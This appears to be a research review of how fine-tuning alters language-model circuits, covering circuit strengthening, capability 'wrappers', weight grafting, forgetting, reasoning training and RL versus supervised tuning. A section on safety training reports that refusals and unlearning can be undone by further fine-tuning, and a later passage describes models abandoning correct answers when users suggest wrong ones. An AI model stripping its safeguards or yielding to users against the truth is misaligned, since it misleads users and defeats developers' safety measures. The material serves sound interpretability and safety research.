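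FLoat's circuit is better evidence that fine-tuning changed something. Using this circuit instead of the 72-head circuit raised accuracy by 10 points in FLoat but only 3 in Llama. Selecting 200 heads in Llama as well would give a fairer estimate of how much the circuit grew.

Results were similar for LoRA and full fine-tuning. The Goat and FLoat circuits were the same size, and each recovered at least 93% of the other model's accuracy.

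The improvement is narrower than "entity tracking" suggests. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested Llama and FLoat on the original version of the boxes task, in which objects are added, removed and moved. For boxes whose contents never changed, FLoat scored 89.3% and Llama 97.9%. For boxes whose contents did change, FLoat scored 5.9% and Llama 4.3%, neither better than a random baseline. Unlike Prakash and colleagues' version, this one used the same wording for the list and the answer, and included two solved examples in the prompt. Arithmetic training may therefore have helped the model look up an object in a reworded sentence, without helping it track changes. Kim and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from extra mathematical training in other model families.

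### Training on the task itself

Goat and FLoat improved on a task that was not in their fine-tuning data. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) instead fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 sentences from the indirect object task, whose circuit was already known. They trained it for up to 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and searched for the circuit again at several points. Before fine-tuning, the right name led the wrong one by an average of 3.55 logits.

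| Epochs | Full model | New circuit | Contribution of components not in the original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 |

The original circuit accounts for most of the lead at every stage, and for nearly all of it by the end. Chhabra and colleagues call this amplification and trace it to three changes: existing heads performed their functions more strongly, new heads took on the same functions, and some backup heads became regular name movers. The direct contribution of one such backup head rose from 0.4 to 1.8 logits. The negative name movers, which lower the right name's score, also became stronger, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened the whole circuit.

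However, a lead of 3.55 logits already makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. So most of the increase is greater confidence on a task the model could already do, which amplifying an existing circuit can easily produce.

Training on wrong answers is a harder test, because strengthening the old circuit would make the model worse at what it is learning. In one corrupted dataset, the sentences ended with the repeated name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five epochs, the average lead fell from 3.55 to −11.06. The name movers promoted the repeated name, the negative name movers suppressed it, and the inhibition heads had lost most of their effect. In another dataset, the sentences ended with a random name. The name movers stopped copying the right name, and the inhibition heads began to suppress both names. A third dataset, which replaced the second mention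 of the repeated name, had no noticeable effect on the circuit.

The changes were mostly within the original circuit, but they also involved a few other heads. Chhabra and colleagues describe the corruption as localised, which is evidence that fine-tuning works on existing components. It doesn't necessarily preserve what those components do, since several of them reversed their function.

Retraining the corrupted models on correct sentences restored the original circuit, again in a stronger form. The same thing happened on the "greater than" task. Training the model to give earlier years removed many attention heads from the circuit and made the MLP block in layer 9 favour earlier years instead of later ones. After three epochs of retraining on correct examples, the missing heads returned and the block favoured later years again, so the pretrained model's solution was evidently still easy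 to reach.

### Newer models

Researchers comparing newer base models with their instruction-tuned versions have also found that both use many of the same attention heads. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when a prompt contradicts a fact they have learned, such as by saying that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Instruction tuning made Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B far less likely to repeat a brief false statement. In Llama, the rate fell from 67.5% to 26.3%.

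In each model family, the most important heads before and after tuning had an overlap index between 0.60 and 0.82. Suppressing the five heads that most favoured the prompt made both the original and tuned versions of each model follow it less, while suppressing random heads had almost no effect. The 50 most important edges overlapped less, with an index of 0.61 in Llama, 0.54 in Gemma and 0.39 in Qwen. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning adjusts the strength of an existing circuit. But their decision rule required only high overlap between heads, so they would have reached the same conclusion however much the edges had changed.

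Other comparisons of models with about 8 billion parameters suggest where the strengthening happens:

- *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version. The important late heads had almost identical effects in the two. The ten strongest early heads in the tuned version had effects more than twice as large as in the base model, though picking the strongest heads after tuning somewhat exaggerates the difference.
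- *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) studied heads that represent the task a prompt calls for. These heads largely overlapped between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and had comparable causal effects.
- Fetterman (2026), in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a model for computer security. Both used a small group of heads in layer 12 to recognise malicious scripts, and security training concentrated the signal there. The two models are siblings that descend from the same base model, so the shared route probably predates both.

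The main counter-evidence comes from training models to write out long chains of reasoning. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared circuits in small Qwen models before and after fine-tuning on such reasoning. About two thirds of the original heads stayed in the circuit, but many new ones joined. The researchers found a similar accumulation of heads in Llama-3.2-1B.

But their method was likely to find new heads. The circuit search contrasted the way each model begins an answer, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" for the reasoning model and "To determine" for the original. Heads that control this change of style would appear in the new circuit even if the model still did the mathematics in the same way.

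The ablations don't settle the question. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing some of the new heads lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. In the 7-billion-parameter version, removing some of the new heads raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. In another 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing about ten new heads brought many scores close to zero. That suggests the model needed those heads, but not that they were specific to reasoning. In the first model, removing heads from a circuit for general-knowledge questions also reduced every mathematics score to zero.

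### How far the result generalises

Nearly all the evidence for strengthening comes from tasks that the original model could already do, at least in part. This is partly unavoidable, because researchers can trace what happens to an old circuit only if it worked before fine-tuning. Llama already solved two thirds of the box problems, and GPT-2 small already favoured the right name. These are the cases in which fine-tuning can make the most use of an existing circuit. Prakash and colleagues say that only work on more tasks and models can show whether their result is typical.

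A later experiment suggests that new skills may behave differently. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 12 tasks. They then let each base model answer using the keys and values that its fine-tuned version had computed for the prompt. Habits such as answering in German mostly transferred to the base model. Skills such as extracting records from text or parsing sentences into a formal structure mostly did not, so the fine-tuned weights had to be active while the model wrote its answer. The comparison with the box task is inexact, because Prakash and colleagues also patched the heads that write the answer. Still, Llama may need heads it already has to use Goat's positional information. A model that starts out failing the task may lack such heads, and Wang, Hu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning such a model mainly changes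 the connections.

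## Can fine-tuning leave an ability intact and change only its use?

When Chhabra and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on wrong names, it stopped giving the right ones, but retraining on correct sentences restored the old circuit. A model can evidently stop using an ability without losing it. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue that fine-tuning rarely alters an ability and usually adds a wrapper that changes how the model uses it.

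Testing whether fine-tuning leaves an ability intact requires knowing which abilities a model has, so the researchers built models for the purpose. Some were small transformers compiled from a hand-written program with a tool called Tracr. Others were transformers with about 3 million parameters, trained on strings generated by an artificial grammar. A third set, with 91 million parameters, learned to write short children's stories from a dataset called TinyStories.

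### What counts as an ability

Jain and colleagues divide each input x into a part that identifies the task, such as "count the a's", and the data x_d, such as a string of letters. If f gives the correct answer for that task, a model M has the capability when some layer l satisfies

Readout_l(M(x)) = f(x_d) for every input x with that task identifier.

Under one standard, a model keeps a capability if a linear function of its activations at layer l can recover the answer, even if the model no longer outputs it. This standard is lenient, since a linear function can also recover information that the model never uses.

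Fine-tuning may add a step g after an old capability f, so that the model computes g(f(x_d)). The old capability is strongly relevant if some g gives the right answer on the whole new task, and weakly relevant if g works only on the fine-tuning examples. For example, recognising sentiment is strongly relevant to continuing a film review in the same tone, but spotting negative words is only weakly relevant, because "not bad" is praise. Jain and colleagues call g a wrapper when a weakly relevant capability is present and they can trace g to specific parts of the model.

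### Counting b's by counting a's

Suppose a model can count a's, and researchers fine-tune it to count b's using only strings in which

number of b's = number of a's + q.

If q is 1, a string with nine a's always has ten b's. The model can get the right answer by counting the a's and adding 1, without looking at the b's. It will then answer 10 even for a string with nine a's and four b's.

The compiled models learned this shortcut at every learning rate (the size of the steps by which training changes the weights). Their accuracy at counting b's was:

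| Learning rate | Trained and tested with the link | Trained with the link, tested without it | Trained and tested without the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| 0.01 | 98.3% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 0.001 | 94.3% | 2.2% | 27.2% |
| 0.0001 | 98.3% | 0.2% | 28.7% |

At the two lowest learning rates, the models never properly learned to count b's from data without the link, although such small updates were enough to add a constant to an existing count.

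The grammar-trained models behaved similarly. When only 0.1% of the counting questions in pretraining had been about b's, a model fine-tuned on linked data scored 100% on strings with the link and 0% on strings without it. Even a model that could already count b's almost perfectly fell to 19.6% accuracy on unlinked strings after 10,000 steps on linked data. Accuracy on those strings stayed at 100% when the link held in only 80% of the fine-tuning examples.

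### Evidence that the old ability survives

To find the wrapper, Jain and colleagues used gradients to estimate which neurons' deletion would most improve the fine-tuned model's counting of a's. In grammar-trained models fine-tuned at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and made the model worse at the new task. In a compiled model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on a's by more than 60%. Some improvement is unsurprising because they chose these units to help the old task, but deleting a few neurons could hardly create a counting procedure, so the old one must have survived.

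Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, support this conclusion. They usually predicted the number of a's about as well from the fine-tuned models as from the original. They did worse when the learning rate was higher and the old capability was only weakly relevant.

The researchers also retrained the models to count a's, their old capability. This took 100 to 1,000 steps if b's had been common in pretraining, which made the old capability strongly relevant. If b's had been rare, the capability was only weakly relevant, which is the case where wrappers form, and retraining took about 3,000 steps. That is only about a third fewer than the 4,500 steps needed by a comparison model that had learned to count b's but not a's, and that model also needed a higher learning rate.

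The story-writing models were a more realistic test. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The control model had never seen a twist in pretraining. When the fine-tuning data only excluded stories with twists, 44% to 69% of the models' stories still had one. Also pairing requests for a twist with stories that lacked one reduced the share to 12%.

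| Retraining steps | Twists removed by the stronger method | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 44% to 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% to 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% to 81% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models recovered faster, although the control eventually caught up on this measure. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only 16 stories. The prediction error on stories with twists is firmer evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models, to a level the control never reached.

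### When no wrapper formed

Some of the compiled models lost the old ability. At a learning rate of 0.1, fine-tuning could damage the counting procedure so badly that retraining at a lower rate did not restore it. At 0.01, models trained on data without the link began to attend to the b's, so they had learned a real new count, though they still attended to the a's as well.

In another task, the compiled program sorted the letters of a string and returned the fifth largest. The model was then fine-tuned to return the letter at a different rank, so it only needed to keep the sorting step and change which entry it read. It did this only at the lowest learning rate, 0.0001. Higher rates distorted the sorting step, yet at 0.1 the model still reached 99.3% on unlinked data. Good performance on a closely related task therefore doesn't show that the old procedure is intact.

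The claim that fine-tuning "rarely" alters capabilities is broader than the evidence. The clearest wrappers formed when the researchers provided a shortcut and the learning rate was low. Low learning rates are normal in practice, but it is unclear how often a model can learn a natural task by adding only a small wrapper.

### Grafting a few thousand weights

If fine-tuning changes little of importance, copying a small part of the change into the base model should carry over the new skill. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested this by "grafting" weights from fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa-base, a language model with roughly 100 million parameters:

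θ_graft = γ ⊙ θ_ft + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_pre.

Here θ_ft and θ_pre are the fine-tuned and pretrained weights, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and γ is a mask with a 1 for each weight to copy and a 0 for the rest. The researchers trained the mask to make the grafted model do well on the task.

When the training sets were large, copying at most 0.01% of the fine-tuned model's weights (fewer than 8,500) into the base model preserved over 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Average accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.3% on tasks with one sentence and from 84.3% to 80.9% on tasks with two. The share of the gain from fine-tuning that carried over is somewhat lower. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.7%. If the base model started at the chance level of 50%, the copied weights kept 91% of the gain.

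This worked when the model had been fine-tuned with plain stochastic gradient descent. With AdamW, a more common training algorithm, no small set of weights was enough unless training also penalised the total change in the weights. However, a model trained on eight tasks at once had small task-specific patches even with AdamW.

In a version of the eight-task model trained with plain gradient descent, the patches for different tasks hardly overlapped. Each patch helped mainly with its own task and a few similar ones, such as two kinds of sentiment analysis. Combining the patches for several tasks kept about 70% of the gains on those tasks.

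By these tests, a patch resembles a module, since researchers can move it into the base model without much effect on unrelated tasks. But it depends on the pretrained weights around it. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the weights outside the selected region to zero instead of their pretrained values, even a region with 90% of the weights failed. A few thousand numbers could hardly contain a full procedure for understanding two sentences, so most of that procedure must be in the pretrained weights.

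That suggests the patch activates existing circuits, but it could also have changed a computation inside them. Part of the skill may also come from training the mask, which is itself a kind of learning, as the masks over random networks showed. Tracing the base model's circuits with and without the patch would be a better test. If the base model already computes the answer internally and the patch only carries it to the output, then the patch activates an ability the model already had.

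### Forgotten facts and hidden facts

Retraining can make an ability look preserved when the model has relearned it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues avoided this problem in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) by retraining on some facts and testing on others. Their model learned the biographies of 100,000 invented people and how to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

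They then retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the unseen half was nearly 100% after those first 150 steps and still 96% at the end of training on the new people. The retraining data did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the facts must have remained in the model.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) found that real and apparent forgetting can happen together. A small transformer was fine-tuned on facts about new people, such as their home cities, and none of the new answers appeared in one group of old facts. Recall of that group collapsed, partly recovered as training continued on the new facts alone, and then slowly declined.

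They explain the collapse with a simplified memory model in which all facts have some structure in common. Early in fine-tuning, the hidden state h of an old fact changes at a rate of approximately

dh/dt = −αδ̄,

where α measures how much structure the facts share and δ̄ is the average gradient of the loss over the new facts. Since neither term depends on the particular old fact, all the old facts move in the same direction. The differences that distinguish them survive, but the output now favours the new answers. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the common shift gets in the way, and training partly reverses it. Smaller changes specific to each fact keep accumulating, and these cause the lasting loss. In the transformer, subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline.

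They also tested OLMo 2 1B, an open language model pretrained on ordinary text. They removed only the strongest direction from the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also made the model worse at recalling the new facts. The removable direction resembles a wrapper, but the slow loss of old knowledge underneath it shows that fine-tuning had not left that knowledge completely intact.

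### What this implies for safety training

Developers fine-tune models to refuse harmful requests and sometimes try to make them forget dangerous knowledge. If this training only adds a wrapper around the unwanted ability, later fine-tuning could expose it. Jain and colleagues warn that this could happen by accident, even when the later task seems unrelated to safety. Zheng and colleagues observed something similar in a Llama chat model, which stopped refusing after a little further training and started again after a little more.

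Further fine-tuning can also undo attempts to remove knowledge. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) proposes that unlearning suppresses the removed information with a shared inhibitor, which would explain why retraining on part of that information also brings back the rest. Unlearning in several stages, intended to create several inhibitors, made models more resistant to such retraining. But in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), none of the methods tested on a 7-billion-parameter model withstood further fine-tuning.

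Suppressing a subject during pretraining may work better. In *DETER* (2026), this more than doubled a model's resistance to learning the subject later, compared with either filtering it out of the data or unlearning it afterwards. The result fits the wrapper account, since later training has less to uncover in a model that never fully acquired the ability.

### Evidence from larger models

A common view is that instruction tuning mainly draws out abilities learned in pretraining. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that about 1,000 examples can be enough. The habits that Loos and Eberle transferred to base models, such as answering in German, fit this view. Loos and Eberle could also mostly remove these habits from the fine-tuned model by giving it the base model's keys and values for the prompt. Much of the effect came from a few positions, including fixed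 formatting tokens in every training example. They suggest that fine-tuning writes an instruction-like signal into these positions, which triggers behaviour the base model can already produce. This explanation does not cover the skills that failed to transfer.

Reasoning models are a harder case, because their training greatly improves their performance. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the improvement without changing the base model's weights. They grouped the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result. For each kind, they trained a vector that, when added to the base model's activations, makes that step more likely.

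The base model then solved mathematics problems while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Whenever the two predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add. Across four models trained by reinforcement learning, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, this method closed an average of 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models. The 32-billion-parameter base model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the reasoning model's 97.2%.

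Choosing the kind of step at random reduced the recovery to 20–28% in the two models tested, and random vectors made the base model worse, so both the timing and the content of the steering mattered. But the reasoning model had to supply the timing throughout, and the vectors had been trained to imitate its output. The method also closed only 49–60% of the gap on harder mathematics problems in the two largest models, which left much of the improvement unexplained.

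The evidence was much weaker for four models trained to imitate another model's written reasoning. The same method recovered an average of only 11% of their improvement. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that these models had learned new ways of reasoning, but acknowledge that their vectors may have missed abilities the base models already had.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that training a single vector at one layer could recover a substantial part of the gain from full fine-tuning. A vector that adds the same values every time can encode little of a new procedure, so the result suggests that training changed how the model uses an ability it already had.

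In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), researchers computed a direction from a base model's activations. Adding this direction to the activations of a fine-tuned reasoning model made it backtrack and reconsider its work, but adding it to the base model did not. The base model already had the representation, so fine-tuning had apparently changed how later parts of the network used it. This change is closer to new connections between old parts than to a wrapper around an intact ability.

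## What changes when the base model cannot yet do the task?

New connections between existing parts are also what Wang, Hu and colleagues found in models that had learned arithmetic. The researchers chose tasks on which Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 24 layers, usually failed. LoRA at rank 32 raised its accuracy considerably:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting numbers up to 100 | 46.9% | 97.4% |
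| Adding and subtracting numbers up to 500 | 9.9% | 69.7% |
| Multiplying and dividing | 39.8% | 96.3% |
| Continuing number sequences | 15.7% | 92.7% |
| Finding least common multiples | 18.8% | 92.8% |
| Evaluating linear functions | 32.0% | 98.6% |

The base model solved some problems of every kind, so these are tasks it did badly, not tasks it could not do at all.

### Tracking the circuit during training

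Wang and colleagues set aside a fifth of each dataset for finding circuits. They ran EAP-IG on the base model and on ten checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), and each time kept the 5% of edges with the highest scores. They measured how much the circuit changed along the way as

change rate = (1/n) Σₜ (units that enter or leave the circuit between checkpoints t and t+1) / (units in the first circuit) × 100%,

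where n is the number of intervals between checkpoints. They calculated it separately for nodes and edges. If the first circuit has 400 nodes and an average of 20 enter or leave in each interval, the change rate for nodes is 5%.

Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes in the tasks on addition and subtraction, sequences, and least common multiples. Most of the edges added or removed were in the middle layers. New nodes appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, and the early layers hardly changed. As accuracy rose, fewer nodes and edges changed from one checkpoint to the next. Edges also changed more than nodes in tests of GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B on addition and subtraction.

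This looks more like rewiring than strengthening or a separate new module, because many old edges dropped out while the components they had joined stayed in the circuit. Wang and colleagues trusted this reading enough to use the edge changes to choose which layers should get larger LoRA matrices. But they did not count how many new edges involved new nodes, so the result could also be a small new module alongside a good deal of rewiring.

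### How much of the change is real?

The change rate divides by the initial number of nodes or edges, which corrects for there being far more edges but not for nodes being harder to remove from a circuit than edges. Pythia-1.4B has 384 attention heads and 24 MLP blocks. Counting edges as Hanna and colleagues did for GPT-2 small gives about 231,000 edges, so a circuit with 5% of them has about 11,600. Each edge connects two components, so there are more than 50 edges per component on average. A component could lose nearly all of its edges and still count as an unchanged node.

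The fixed cut-off can also make uneven strengthening look like rewiring. The circuit always contains 5% of the edges, so each edge that enters displaces another, even if the displaced edge has not weakened, and the swap counts as two changes.

Circuit searches are also noisy. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly resampled the examples for three standard tasks and searched for the circuit again each time, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Circuits from the same model had an average overlap index of 0.56. For circuits of equal size, that means about 28% of the edges are replaced by new ones. Counting both removed and added edges, the change rate would be 56%, even though the model has not changed.

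That figure is probably too pessimistic for the Pythia experiment. Many of the circuits in Méloux and colleagues' study had only a few dozen edges, and using the same examples at every checkpoint, as Wang and colleagues seem to have done, removes much of the sampling noise. The decline in changes over training also suggests that the early changes were real, since there is no obvious reason for noise in the search to shrink as a model learns. But the decline isn't evidence for rewiring over strengthening, because training changes the weights less as the errors get smaller, which would slow either process.

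### A faithful circuit in a model that fails

It may seem odd that a circuit for addition can exist in a model that is bad at adding. Wang and colleagues define faithfulness as

1 − |F(M) − F(C)| / F(M),

where F(M) is the full model's performance and F(C) is the circuit's. If the model scores 0.20 and the circuit scores 0.16, the circuit is 80% faithful. Before fine-tuning, faithfulness was 77.5% for addition and subtraction up to 100 and over 80% for most other tasks, much the same as afterwards. A high score means that the circuit behaves like the model, including its mistakes. It does not mean that the circuit can add.

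What the base model's circuit does instead depends on how the researchers corrupted the prompts. For addition and subtraction, they changed the operation, so an edge scores highly if it carries information about the plus or minus sign and that information affects the output. A model could use such edges to guess an answer of about the right size. The researchers would then be comparing a circuit for guessing with a circuit for calculating. Fine-tuning would still have changed the connections, but the base model would have had no working addition circuit to rewire.

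Wang and colleagues don't report a comparison with random circuits, which would be a useful check on the faithfulness scores. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) makes this comparison for another search method. Its circuit for indirect objects contained 0.4% of the model's nodes and was more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits, even when those had about 60% of the nodes.

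Wang and colleagues compared their models with a randomly initialised one, which is important because interpretability methods can find structure where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks. Wang and colleagues altered between 10% and 90% of the examples, for instance by changing 7 + 12 to 7 + 15, then searched for circuits again and measured how many edges the old and new ones shared. The circuits were much more stable in the base and fine-tuned models than in the random one.

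So the base model's circuit reflects something learned in pretraining, not just the architecture or the search method. But that could be a general ability to read numbers and operators. Wang and colleagues could also have used the same stability scores as a noise baseline by comparing them with the overlap between circuits at different checkpoints.

A more direct test of rewiring would be to run only the base circuit's edges in the fine-tuned model and check whether they can still do the task. Prakash and colleagues ran this kind of test on attention heads in Llama, but Wang and colleagues did not run it on edges.

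In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) combined edge comparisons with ablation to study a more drastic kind of retraining. Developers had converted ordinary language models, which write from left to right, into diffusion models, which fill in masked words in any order. The researchers kept 1,000 edges from each model and used only problems that both versions solved.

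Qwen2.5-7B could already identify indirect objects, and its circuit for this task shared about 320 edges with that of its converted version, Dream. Ablating the shared edges cut accuracy to 28.1%, while ablating the same number of unshared edges left it at 92.4%. In Countdown, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 23.6% to 47.7% after conversion, and the two circuits shared only about 16 edges. The important edges moved from the middle of the network to the early layers, and ablating the early structures did more damage than ablating random or late ones.

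That would be expected if models replace more of their circuitry on tasks they start out doing badly. But Qwen and Dream shared more edges when filling in missing text, a task on which the conversion improved accuracy, than when identifying indirect objects, and in a second pair of models, the circuits shared few edges on any task. The conversion also changed the training objective and let the model attend to later words, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of low initial accuracy.

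### Storing a fact and using it

New facts are something the base model does lack. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on facts from biomedical and academic databases. Before fine-tuning, the models could answer only 4% to 6% of the questions about these facts. The test was whether the fine-tuned models could combine the facts. For example, one pair of facts was that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3, and the models had to name the drug that targets proteins expressed in embryos.

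After LoRA training on 1,000 biomedical facts, the models recalled about 99% of them individually but correctly answered only 8% to 18% of the two-step questions. Dai and colleagues call this the knowing–using gap. The models might have stored the facts in a form that only lets them repeat the facts, or in a place where the circuit for two-step questions can't use them.

They developed self-patching to distinguish these possibilities. While the model answers the two-step question, they take its vector for "embryo" at one layer, insert it at another, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They try every pair of layers. The patch adds no outside information, so if it produces the right answer, the model must already have had the information it needed.

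| Model | Single facts | Two-step questions | With the best self-patch | With a vector from an unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 44.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 50.4% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.3% | 12.6% | 40.4% | 20.7% |

The useful vectors came from early and late layers, and they worked when moved to the middle layers. Dai and colleagues conclude that the facts are stored outside the layers that do the reasoning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues traced a similar failure in a small transformer, where a fact was available only in layers that the second step couldn't use.

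The gains from self-patching are an upper limit, because a question counts as solved if *any* pair of layers gives the right answer, and Qwen2.5-3B's 36 layers make 1,296 pairs. The control with unrelated vectors had only 36 chances, because it moved each vector only to the same layer of the other question. Some of the difference between the last two columns may therefore come from self-patching's extra attempts. It is more reassuring that much the same pairs of layers worked (r = 0.80) when the vector came from the question the model had trained on instead of the two-step question.

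Models that learn to use new facts may also do so only some time after memorising them. When Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with LoRA on only the facts needed for one two-step question, it took about 11 epochs to memorise them. It learned to answer the question in roughly a third of runs, at about epoch 17. In larger models, the information was often present before the model could use it. At the moment of memorisation, at least one patch already gave the right answer in 63% of the successful Qwen2.5-7B runs and 73% of the successful Llama-3.1-8B runs, while the unpatched models answered correctly in only 5% and 12%. Once a model can repeat a fact, the training loss is close to zero, so training puts little pressure on the model to make the fact available anywhere else.

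The researchers then added that pressure through an extra loss term, which pulled the entity's vector at the layer halfway through the network towards its vector at the layer three quarters of the way through. With this one fixed pair of layers and no patching at test time, accuracy on two-step questions rose from 9.6% to 18.7% in Qwen2.5-3B. Applying the same term to the words just before the entity had no effect. This is better evidence than the best-patch scores that the location of a fact matters. However, the gain was small in Llama-3.2-3B (from 13.2% to 15.7%), and every model still failed most of the questions.

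Fine-tuning can therefore add information without making the connections needed to use it. In the arithmetic experiment, the model trained on the task itself, so it had to form whatever connections the task required. Here, the training examples required only single facts.

### Mechanisms that the base model lacked

Rewired arithmetic and misplaced facts both involve abilities that the base model had at least in part. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes the best candidate for a mechanism that fine-tuning created. The paper added a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to the activations of Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The base model said yes about 40% of the time with or without an injection. The instruction-tuned model said yes in 39% of the trials with an injection and in none without one.

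In the tuned model, "gate" features in the later layers push the model towards answering "No". An injected vector activates many features in earlier layers that each weakly suppress the gates, and the model can then answer "Yes". When the researchers held the 200 strongest gates at their normal values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. In the base model, the most important gate responded much less to injections.

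There is good evidence that fine-tuning built this circuit, but it may have used features the base model already had. Many of the gates respond to text that precedes or forms part of a negative answer, which is also useful for predicting ordinary text. In OLMo 3.1 32B, training a LoRA adapter on 5,000 pairs of better and worse answers was enough to produce the ability, whichever of the tested subject areas the pairs came from. Because so little training on unrelated material was needed, the model seems more likely to have connected existing features in a new way than to have learned all of them from scratch.

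The new attention heads that Park and colleagues found in reasoning models are also hard to classify. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on written reasoning, about half of the new heads joined the circuit within 100 steps, and most of them stayed. But amplifying these heads by 30% in the original model raised its score on one mathematics benchmark and lowered it on two others. The heads were evidently already doing something before fine-tuning, even though the circuit search had left them out.

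A behaviour can also look new after fine-tuning because the test of the base model did not elicit it. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied how models abandon a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. In chat format, the Llama-3.1-8B base model seldom did this. After LoRA training on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained such a suggestion, it did so at least as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Replacing the outputs of eight attention heads with their outputs when the suggestion was absent reversed 54% to 73% of the changed answers, compared with at most 3% for random heads.

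Most of the base models that Gupta and colleagues tested already gave in to the user when they read the questions as plain text, which suggests that fine-tuning did not create the circuit for giving in. When the same questions were in chat format, the base models rarely got the answer right in the first place, so they had few correct answers to abandon. The base Gemma model in the introspection study also had to answer in an improvised chat format, which may account for some of its failure.

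## Does the training method change how much of the model is reused?

Most of the fine-tuned models described so far learned by imitation. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example answers from people or from another model, and training makes those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several answers of its own to each question and receives a score for each. Training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. For a question x, an answer y and a model π, the two methods minimise:

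SFT: −E[log π(y|x)], with y from a fixed set of examples

RL: −E[A(x, y) log π(y|x)], with y from the model itself

A(x, y) is the advantage, which measures how much better y scored than the model's other answers to x.

### Learning from the model's own answers

Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and both B and C are correct. If RL removes the wrong answer and leaves the others in proportion, the model gives B 75% of the time and C 25%. SFT on examples where the answer is always C produces a model that always answers C. Both models are always right, but the second has moved further from the original. The KL divergence from the original, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is 0.92 for the first and 2.30 for the second.

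*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that removing wrong answers in this way is the smallest change, by this measure, that makes a model always right. It also proves, under simplifying assumptions, that a basic form of RL converges to the correct solution closest to the starting model.

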